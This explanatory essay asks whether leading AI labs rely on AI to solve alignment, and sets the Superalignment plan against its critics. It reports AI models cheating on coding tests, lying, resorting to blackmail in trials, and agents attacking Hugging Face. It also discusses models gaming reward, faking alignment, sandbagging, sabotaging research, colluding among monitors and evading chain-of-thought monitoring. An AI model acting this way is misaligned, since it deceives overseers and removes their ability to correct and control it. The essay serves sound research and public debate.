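# Do the leading AI labs all rely on AI to solve alignment? The plan and its critics

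## What is the plan to have AI do alignment research?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Several of the companies building the most capable systems expect AI to do much of the alignment research. Today's models would help researchers make the next ones safe, later models would do most of the work, and people would supervise a research effort far larger than they could staff themselves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a plan of this kind in August 2022 and set up a team to carry it out in July 2023. Critics of the plan, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky and the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think it cannot work.

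The plan grew out of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT usable. People compare a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and further training steers the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. This works better than many researchers expected. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported that people preferred InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, to an ordinary pretrained model a hundred times its size. The extra training used less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining GPT-3.

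But the method assumes that people can tell good work from bad. Most people can do that for two short summaries, but hardly anyone can find all the flaws in a large codebase, and when reviewers miss a flaw, training rewards code that merely looks right. Leike, Schulman and Wu warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Reviewers would usually be unable to find all the flaws in the work of a superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Leike also told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 podcast interview, that nobody could read everything produced by an AI workforce equivalent to millions of people.

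### Assistance, delegation and handover

A lab can rely on AI for alignment research to very different degrees, and statements about "using AI for alignment" often don't specify how much.

In *assistance*, humans still do the research and AI helps them. OpenAI's example from 2022 was a model that wrote critical comments on summaries. People who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average, and the comments also helped with summaries that other people had deliberately made plausible but wrong.

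*Delegation* means AI carries out projects that humans choose and judge. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, gave examples in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic's researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and the agent tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate model scores the transcript, and the researchers use the results to decide what to fix.

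*Handover* goes further because AI also does the choosing and the judging. Leike's 2023 description comes close, with AI doing 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, including choosing research directions, and working out how to align its own successor. Leike still wanted some people to follow what the systems were doing at a high level, so humans would keep a little control.

### From the 2022 plan to Superalignment

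In a 2022 post, OpenAI proposed to train models with human feedback, then train models that help people evaluate other models, and finally train models that do alignment research. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI systems became, and thought one would be very hard to find. So it set the more modest goal of building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing AI's research and less producing their own, until AI did almost all of the intellectual labour. OpenAI acknowledged that the models of 2022 were not yet capable enough to do this.

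In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team first planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets alignment research with little human help.

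The AI must first be capable enough to do alignment research. The team had tried GPT-4 on its own research and found it not very useful, but Leike expected larger training runs to make AI capable enough, and he left that work to others. The remaining task was to make the system trustworthy, which OpenAI divided into training, validation and stress tests.

Training a model requires feedback on its work, even when people cannot easily judge that work unaided. OpenAI's main answer was scalable oversight, a set of methods for judging such work, usually with help from AI. Suppose a model writes a program. Humans are bad at spotting bugs, but a second model, acting as a critic, can point to a suspicious line, and a human can then often see that the bug is real. Together, the human and the critic can supervise harder tasks than the human could alone. The models they train become better critics,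 and the process repeats.

To measure whether this helps, Leike proposed planting a subtle flaw in a good answer, showing people either version at random, and counting how often they catch the flaw with and without assistance. Another test compares how often a model can pick out the flawed version when trained specifically to do so with how often the same model mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. A wide gap would mean that the model can detect flaws that it doesn't tell the reviewer about. Leike (2022) reported in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that the gap was surprisingly small but did not shrink as models grew.

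Oversight cannot cover everything, so the team also studied generalisation, or how a model behaves on tasks nobody supervises. They split existing datasets into easy problems, which a small model got right, and harder ones. They then looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set.

Validation is meant to catch a system that only pretends to want to help. Such a system might produce research as good as a sincere one's for a long time, and could slip in techniques that would give it more power once people adopted them. Leike therefore wanted checks that play no part in training, so that training could not simply produce a model that passes them. One was an automated search for bad behaviour. Another was automated interpretability, in which AI examines a model's internal computations. OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. Leike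 said most of the explanations were poor, but the procedure covered a whole model, which no team of humans could do by hand. He also suggested training one model through scalable oversight and another through generalisation, and having each check the other's answers.

The team would stress-test its methods by deliberately building misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them. The models' hidden goals would be harmless, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. It would be useful to measure how much help the experimenters must give a model before it lies consistently enough to avoid detection. If it needs a lot of help, models are less likely to be close to becoming deceptive by accident.

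Once the researcher passed, OpenAI would run very many copies of it. Leike expected the copies to work out how to align a better version of themselves before attempting to align superintelligence. That version would take on a wider range of problems and do the same for its successor, and so on. Leike did not know what the final solution would look like, but he hoped for formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees.

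The team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques it would use, to have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026, and to have solved the problem by mid-2027. A play-money prediction market gave this a 15% chance. Leike thought there was an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% the year before.

### Leike's argument

Much of that confidence rests on a change of target, from aligning a superintelligence to aligning one system about as good as people are at alignment research. Such a system can be limited in ways that a commercial product cannot. In the December 2022 essay, Leike noted that it would not need internet access, persistent memory or the ability to set its own goals, and that it could be worse than humans at most things outside its field. It would not have to report every flaw it detected, provided that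 people had some other way to find them. It could also be slow and expensive. An internal research system only has to be a better option than hiring more people, while a chatbot that gives up ability for safety loses customers.

Leike stated the requirement more precisely in *Alignment is not solved*: the model must be as good as its makers at alignment research, and they must trust it more than themselves to do that research well. The makers are in a decent position to judge this because the system would be working in their own field at a level they can follow. If humans could in principle have found a way to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too.

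The plan would be of little use if checking the system's research took as much effort as doing it. Leike holds that evaluation is easier than generation across a very wide range of tasks. Many computer science problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to verify, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. For research, Leike pointed to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more to write and four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. As Leike conceded, this is evidence about what gets into NeurIPS, which doesn't establish that the accepted papers are right.

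Another argument is that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers working without AI would be stuck too. Whoever solved the problem could not convince anyone else, so each developer would have to solve it again from scratch. Leike allowed for exceptions to the rule that evaluation is easier, such as work that an adversary has designed to mislead, and critics dispute that the rule applies to alignment research at all.

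If AI researchers can be trusted and their work is practical to check, more computing power can produce more alignment research. If AI does 99% of the tasks in almost no time, the people doing the remaining 1% can get through a hundred times as much research. At 99.9%, they can get through a thousand times as much. Leike described to Filan automated researchers that do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even one thousand years' worth a week would take about 52,000 people working full time, and the Superalignment team had about 20. Leike thought AI capabilities were reasonably likely to rise very fast, and saw no way for human researchers to keep up unaided if they did.

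The same automation would also speed up work on making AI more capable. Leike replied that companies will automate that work anyway. Alignment has far fewer people, so an equal supply of AI labour would help it proportionally more. Companies could also shift resources between the two kinds of research much more easily, because reassigning chips is simpler than persuading scientists to change fields.

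Finally, Leike thought language models were unusually well suited to alignment research because they already contain a great deal of information about what people value, much of the research consists of reading and writing text or code, and the models of 2022 did not pursue goals of their own "out of the box". The last reason has held up least well. Companies later used reinforcement learning to train models to act as agents, and some of them behaved badly. In the 2026 essay, Leike admitted to having been "pretty nervous" early in 2025 and listed models that cheated on coding tests, lied frequently or resorted to blackmail in trials.

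Leike became optimistic again because the behaviour proved easy to reduce. The Claude models from September and November 2025 did much better on Anthropic's automated audits than those from May. Leike called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. A fairly simple set of training data also reduced one form of misbehaviour by agents, which includes blackmail, to about zero. Claude was also writing almost all of the alignment team's research code by then, and one model had passed the team's interview on research brainstorming. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

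Research taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking, remained hard to train. Leike did not see this as a major obstacle, because researchers spend only a small fraction of their time on it and progress in several areas can now be measured. Leike still considered the alignment of superintelligence unsolved, and called current models "easy mode" because people can read and understand what they produce.

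### What became of the team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In December 2023 it published experiments in weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a stronger model on the judgements of a weaker one as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI. In May 2024 Sutskever and then Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

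Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said that nobody had ever specified how to count the 20% or how to spread it over the four years. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024).

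OpenAI later described the pledge more broadly. In a 2024 letter to US lawmakers, which NDTV reported, it said it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, added that this meant safety efforts across the entire company. The 2023 announcement partly supports that reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had set the 20% aside for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than safety in general.

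Schulman and Wu, Leike's co-authors on the 2022 plan, had also left by August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Leike had moved to Anthropic in May "to continue the superalignment mission", according to the announcement quoted in an earlier Fortune newsletter (2024). The new team there would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research.

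## Do all the leading labs depend on it?

Critics often say the leading labs share one safety strategy, because each leaves the hardest part of alignment to AI that doesn't exist yet. This claim is easier to check now than in 2022, when MIRI challenged the labs to write down their plans.

The journalist Kelsey Piper made a broader version of this argument in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026). According to Piper, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI. People would read the results, review reports written by AI and try to check that the systems were still on task. Piper thinks people don't have enough attention to monitor that many AI systems doing research, so they would have to rely on AI reports of what other AI was doing. Piper called this the plan for "next spring", about a year before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

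Piper was writing about AI development as a whole. A lab could in principle automate its work on more capable models and leave alignment research to people, so it matters where each lab puts alignment research on the scale from assistance to handover. It also matters what the lab would do if the automated research failed. It might have another way to align superintelligence, try to contain a system it could not align, or decide not to build superintelligence.

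### OpenAI

OpenAI fits the charge best. On 6 September 2026 it published a progress report, *Research acceleration* (2026), and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the report, OpenAI announced that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision, and OpenAI says it is building it partly because it might help with alignment.

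In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) listed three priorities for OpenAI. The first is to build this researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to remain involved as AI improves itself. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but considers automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement more urgent. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same.

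Pachocki's main worry is how models behave in situations unlike their training. OpenAI rewards models for behaviour that fits a written specification, which works well on average but can fail in cases the training did not cover. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. They followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. Developers can also build on the good behaviour a model picks up from its pretraining data, but if they then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to suit those goals. Pachocki wrote that there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

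For now, OpenAI delegates research tasks to AI agents. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development at that point. The September figures cover AI research in general, with no separate count for alignment.

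OpenAI says it will slow down or stop if alignment falls behind, and it has held back work on particular models before. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because early evidence suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. A lab can evidently stop work on one model without slowing down much overall, a problem that OpenAI itself pointed out.

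In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI also relies on containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists sandboxes, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring alongside alignment.

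To monitor its models, OpenAI has relied mainly on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. But Pachocki reported that this is becoming less reliable for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out.

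Pachocki concluded that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", and called for voluntary slowdowns, mandatory safety standards and international coordination. Yet Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. If OpenAI alone stopped, it would therefore risk falling behind.

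### Anthropic

Anthropic also delegates much of its research, but its staff have written more about what people must still do. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. People were still better at choosing which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In an alignment project published that April, for example, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

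Some of that judgement may be moving to AI too. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour, and asked various Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, but the test doesn't show that they choose better than researchers do in general.

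Anthropic's researchers give several reasons for automating alignment research. Leike argued that human researchers could not keep up unaided if AI advanced very fast. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives a more modest reason. Public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, so an AI can propose a training method, try it and see whether the scores improve. This is a good reason to automate alignment research, but only on problems people know how to measure.

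Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, discussed those harder problems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. Hubinger described the plan much as its critics do, as getting as far as possible before meeting the hard problems, then using the best model available to do the research that solves them. Hubinger called this "a very good plan".

Hubinger thinks the hard problems are overseeing systems whose work people can no longer check, and making sure those systems behave well for the right reasons. Current models are still easy to catch when they misbehave. Hubinger worries most about training future models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such training could reward a model for acquiring resources and power, and a model with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to pretend to be aligned.

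Hubinger argued that people must still work on these problems themselves. Automation will probably be gradual, so alignment research may still need a lot of human labour when the hard problems arrive. Researchers who haven't worked on them won't know what they are building the automated researcher to do, or how well it is doing. There may also be too little time to leave all of this work until the end, especially if labs are racing.

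The plan's most awkward problem is that somebody has to align the automated researcher first. If that requires solving some of the hard problems, the researcher will come too late to help with them. Leike answers that a system about as good as its makers at alignment research is much easier to align than a superintelligence. Hubinger leaves the question open because the answer depends on whether the hard problems appear before or after models become good at alignment research.

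In its June article, Anthropic is less confident about the later stages. If AI starts building its own successors, Anthropic expects people to move mostly into oversight and verification, and it is "least certain" about how anyone would solve alignment then. The models might find solutions that people had missed, or be wise enough to stop if they could not. Or rare misbehaviour might compound as each generation built the next, until people lost control. Anthropic thinks people might be unable to tell which was happening.

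As a fallback, Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if everyone could verify it. It acknowledges that one lab could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would mostly change who was in the lead. The tools for verifying a joint pause don't exist yet, so this fallback is still only a proposal. Hubinger adds a second layer of defence called AI control, which means making it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage research. Hubinger thinks good enough control would let people get useful alignment research even from a fairly misaligned model, at least up to some level of capability.

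### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has explicitly set its approach apart from OpenAI's. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote that OpenAI focuses on automating alignment research. They agreed that labs should automate this research where feasible, but saw automation "as a way to accelerate alignment research, rather than as the primary aim".

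Their own approach has two lines of defence. First, they try to train an aligned model through scalable oversight, for instance by having two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers while a human decides which is right. Second, in case the training fails, they treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. AI has a large role in this approach, but mostly as an assistant to human overseers.

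The contrast with OpenAI gets much weaker at higher levels of capability. The paper deals mainly with AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future research. Shah and colleagues expect that by the time anyone develops superintelligence, automated researchers may have made human ones obsolete. They therefore think a key part of safety will be "bootstrapping", in which already aligned AI systems design the next ones and align them better than humans could. This is handover, very close to what Leike proposed for OpenAI. Shah and colleagues differ from Leike mostly on whether a lab should make the automated researcher its main goal now.

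DeepMind might also come to rely on AI for safety work sooner than it plans to. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will speed up its own development so much that people have very little time to notice new problems. In that case, they write, AI may have to take on more of the safety work. They think they could adapt their approach to produce an AI that does safety research, though that was not its main purpose.

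Shah and colleagues think their second line of defence would not help much with bootstrapping. It aims to stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, which is a much weaker goal than getting the model to try its best to align a successor. A misaligned model could also sabotage the research in ways that people would struggle to detect, because new research is hard to verify. Hubinger is more hopeful about getting good research out of a model that people don't trust, though only within some range of capabilities. If Shah and colleagues are right, containment might give people more time, but they would still need an aligned model to do the research.

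Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, thinks an AI that greatly speeds up capabilities research should speed up alignment research too, rather than leave it behind. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that most useful alignment work looks a lot like ordinary machine-learning research. Researchers see what is going wrong, predict what will go wrong in the next few models, and run experiments to fix it. Shah thought the two kinds of research still differ a good deal today, but he expected the differences to be fairly small by the time AI could automate either. He saw no need to prepare much in advance, because nobody knows yet what those systems will be like. He was more worried about governance, which needs different skills and may be slower to adopt AI.

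This is a reasonable argument if alignment research is mostly that kind of work. The 2025 paper, however, called it hard to predict which side would gain more in the long run. Pachocki observed that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others, which is a problem if the hardest parts of alignment are also the hardest to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly objects that automated researchers would have to do many tasks that people cannot supervise well. Shah's argument also requires labs to devote enough computing power to alignment, which is a demanding condition, judging by what former members of OpenAI's Superalignment team said about their 20%.

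DeepMind's more recent work doesn't suggest that it has adopted OpenAI's plan. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe research on monitoring, interpretability, oversight and several other areas, none of them devoted to automating alignment research. Some of their tools do help researchers, including one that uses AI agents to report how a safety technique has changed a model's behaviour.

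But future AI has become more important to the team as its priorities have shifted. It used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided working on Gemini's immediate problems. Now it puts more effort into aligning current Gemini models, partly because it expects the lessons to carry over to systems that can substantially speed up AI research. It also wants Gemini models to be aligned because they might drive that research themselves quite soon. The team still works on overseeing superhuman systems, mostly through debates between AI models, so it isn't leaving that problem entirely to future AI.

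Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on AI control if developers can no longer learn much from a model's chain of thought. In the Wiblin interview, Shah's median estimate was that chain-of-thought monitoring would last around four to five years. Nine months later, Pachocki reported that it was already becoming less reliable at OpenAI. DeepMind may need AI control earlier than Shah expected, unless its own models prove easier to monitor.

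### Other developers

A search found no similar plans from Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft or the main Chinese developers. They may well use AI in their alignment research, but without a statement from them we can't tell how much they depend on it. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, but that role shows what he supported in 2023, which may have little to do with what the company is doing now.

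According to Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, about 1,337 people signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Safe Superintelligence. The statement does not commit their employers to anything, and people with almost any view on whether humans or AI should do alignment research could want to control the pace of automation.

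| Lab | Stated role of AI in alignment research | Fallback | Source date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegation now; an automated researcher by March 2028, under human supervision | Slow or stop; contain and monitor models | September and November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Delegation now; Hubinger wants AI to do most of the work on the hard problems eventually | Pause if others verifiably do; AI control | November 2025 and June 2026 |
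| Google DeepMind | Mainly assistance now; handover expected before superintelligence | Access limits, monitoring and AI control | April 2025 and July 2026 |
| Meta, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft, main Chinese developers | No statement found | No statement found | None |

It is therefore too strong to say that all the leading labs depend on AI to solve alignment. The evidence covers three labs, and only OpenAI has made building an automated researcher part of its top priority. But the critics are right that researchers at all three expect, or at least hope, that AI will do much of the work of aligning superintelligence, and that none of these labs has a method its human researchers expect to complete without that help. The labs' fallbacks are to contain AI or stop building it, so if the automated research failed, they would still not know how to align a superintelligence.

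## Why do Yudkowsky, MIRI and others expect it to fail?

In December 2022, a few months after OpenAI published its plan, MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote a post on behalf of his colleagues Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They disagreed with the plan, which they described as a version of using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. They argued that a written plan puts a developer's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and notice when new evidence undermines an assumption. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had one, even in secret. Soares guessed that people at each company had plans or parts of plans but had never agreed on one.

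All three companies have since written at length about alignment, but Yudkowsky and Soares still reject the idea of relying on AI to solve it. They discuss the idea on pages 188–192 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A critical response, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, quotes the central passage, from page 190. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve alignment and, if it was honest, would tell its makers so. The makers would need an AI "smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", but they shouldn't build such an AI, and couldn't trust it, before they had solved alignment.

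Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the book's online supplement, that an AI would have to be very capable to solve alignment. People who try to solve it directly, instead of planning to delegate it, usually find they need to understand far more about intelligence and how to build it. Scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. They think an AI that could finish the job would be smart enough to plan and deceive. They also doubt that people could tell a correct solution from a flawed one, which would be a problem even with an honest AI.

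The passage on page 190 makes two claims that are easy to confuse, though either could be true without the other. The first is that people must solve alignment before they can trust an AI to solve it. The second is that no AI is both smart enough to do the work and weak enough to be safe.

### Circularity

Hubinger left open whether a lab could align its automated researcher without first solving the hard problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think it couldn't. The essay *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* describes labs with this plan as "admitting defeat". It argues that the labs face a problem so hard they don't expect to solve it themselves, that they don't know how hard it is, and that they propose to solve it with a technique nobody has used.

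Leike answers that a roughly human-level researcher is a much easier target than a superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for at least part of this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He says that building an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the top human experts can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the researcher. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also do it by building the automated researcher first, and probably faster. This might even work if people couldn't align a superintelligence unaided.

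This is a good reason to prefer one route to the other, but it doesn't show that either works, and Carlsmith accepts that both might fail.

The response to the book lowers the requirement further, arguing that developers only need agents they can trust with one-year machine-learning research projects. They don't need an AI they could trust with absolute power, a test that most humans would fail too. If developers have trained an agent to follow instructions on such projects, the author sees no strong reason to expect it to stop following them on similar ones. Those agents would then start a chain of successors like the one Leike described, so no system would ever have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

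The author suggests two ways for agents that can handle 12-month projects to train one that can handle 24-month projects. Many of them could work together to score a single piece of its work. Or they could give it hard forecasting questions from the past, to which they know the answers but it doesn't.

Commenters on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* objected that this still assumes the conclusion. One thought that an agent worth trusting with a year of research would already be something like a solution to alignment. The commenter pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Those are comparatively easy to police because software can check whether the model has tampered with the tests, but alignment research has no such check.

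The same commenter asked what happens if alignment has, say, a 98% chance of surviving each generation. It would then have about an 82% chance of surviving ten generations and slightly less than a 50% chance of surviving 35. The problems may also change from one generation to the next. A technique that stops one model from making things up won't necessarily help stop the next from flattering its users. The author replied to this kind of worry that the AI labour available for oversight grows along with the abilities that need overseeing.

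The plan is not strictly circular, however, because developers already trust AI with some work without having solved alignment. The plan requires them to extend that trust to longer and harder projects. They may be unable to, but they can partly find out by trying.

### No safe middle

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that even if a lab builds an AI researcher that is trustworthy but only modestly capable, it won't be smart enough to solve alignment, and that by the time the lab has one that is smart enough, the lab can no longer trust it.

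MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* explains why AI might become useful and dangerous at the same time. Solving a hard problem over a long period takes persistence, including a habit of finding ways around obstacles. If a system with that habit has a goal its developers didn't intend, their attempts to correct it or shut it down are obstacles too. MIRI also expects AI to spend little time near human level. In Go, AI took a year to go from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* made a similar point in 2022, citing AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

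Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* that if labs had AI systems watch each other, systems smart enough to be useful would probably collude. They think the danger would be greatest when a solution to alignment was nearly ready, because an aligned superintelligence would end the other systems' chance of getting what they wanted. And if a lab did catch its AI cheating, the lab would still need to know how to fix the problem.

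Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more sympathetic. In a February 2026 post, excerpted on the *Jan Leike* page of the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, he agreed with Leike that automated research is the best hope. But he thought it requires a "golden middle", where AI is simple enough to align fully and smart enough to do useful research on aligning superintelligence, and that the alignment of current models must be deep rather than shallow.

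Carlsmith gives a reason to expect such a middle, at least in terms of capability. An AI able to escape human control could probably do alignment research at the level of top human experts, since a rogue AI would eventually need that ability to make sure its successors shared its goals. So for some time before anyone lost control, somebody would probably have had an AI capable enough to do the research. They would still have to get the AI to do it. An AI secretly pursuing its own goals could sabotage its research or pretend to be worse at it than it was, and Carlsmith finds the idea of extracting good research from such a system "quite scary".

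Quantity might also make up for a lack of genius. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy human researchers, working at ten times human speed. Within months, they could do far more research than the field has done so far. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that even this wouldn't be enough, which is a much stronger claim than saying that one human-level AI wouldn't be enough.

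AI abilities have turned out to be very uneven, and an AI can evidently be far ahead of most experts at one kind of intellectual work but behind them at another. Clark described a 2026 experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the main research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents were good at the engineering, but the papers' human authors rejected both attempts, partly because neither contained anything new. In the same issue of his newsletter, Clark reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

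But this only helps if the useful abilities come before the dangerous ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same summer that other agents were failing to write a publishable paper. Hacking a company takes far less ability than overpowering humanity, but it isn't encouraging that the dangerous ability came first.

The speed of AI progress also matters. In the comments on *The Problem*, someone who appears to be one of its authors agreed that research on controlling untrusted AI is important and is more likely to work if progress is slow and gradual. But the commenter remained more pessimistic than the person they were answering about how much labs would get out of human-level AI before it was too late.

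### Time and incentives

Even if AI can be capable enough to help with alignment while still being safe, labs have to use it for that. The essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* asks whether companies with human-level AI would use it for alignment or mostly to make their models more capable. Their record with human researchers isn't reassuring. Leike himself pointed out that far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities.

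Simon Lermen argued in a 2026 talk, *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment. A LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gave a reason this might be true no matter how much effort developers put into alignment. Developers can judge capabilities research by fairly objective measures, such as how much money the AI earns, and they can try again when an experiment fails. In alignment they have to rely on human judgement, which may be wrong, and some failures would be permanent. If capabilities research is easier to automate, giving alignment an equal share of the AI labour won't make it keep pace with capabilities.

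Labs could give it a larger share. They could also slow down, as OpenAI has done with particular models, and Pachocki has called for voluntary slowdowns across the industry. But a lab that slows down alone may just fall behind. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that even if all the leading developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, because weaker developers would later be able to build the same thing.

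*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, concedes much of this. Staff at the leading labs published it on 28 July 2026 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories include Leike, Pachocki, Schulman and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). According to Clark, the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also signed.

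The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control, they warned. Industry and governments "may need the option to buy time", but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

OpenAI also supported the idea as a company. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and that Altman had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

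So the people carrying out the plan largely agree with its critics about the incentives, but they disagree about whether labs should keep going while someone develops a way to slow down. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026) calling on the labs to set up a joint pacing framework immediately and to keep cooperating until alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities.

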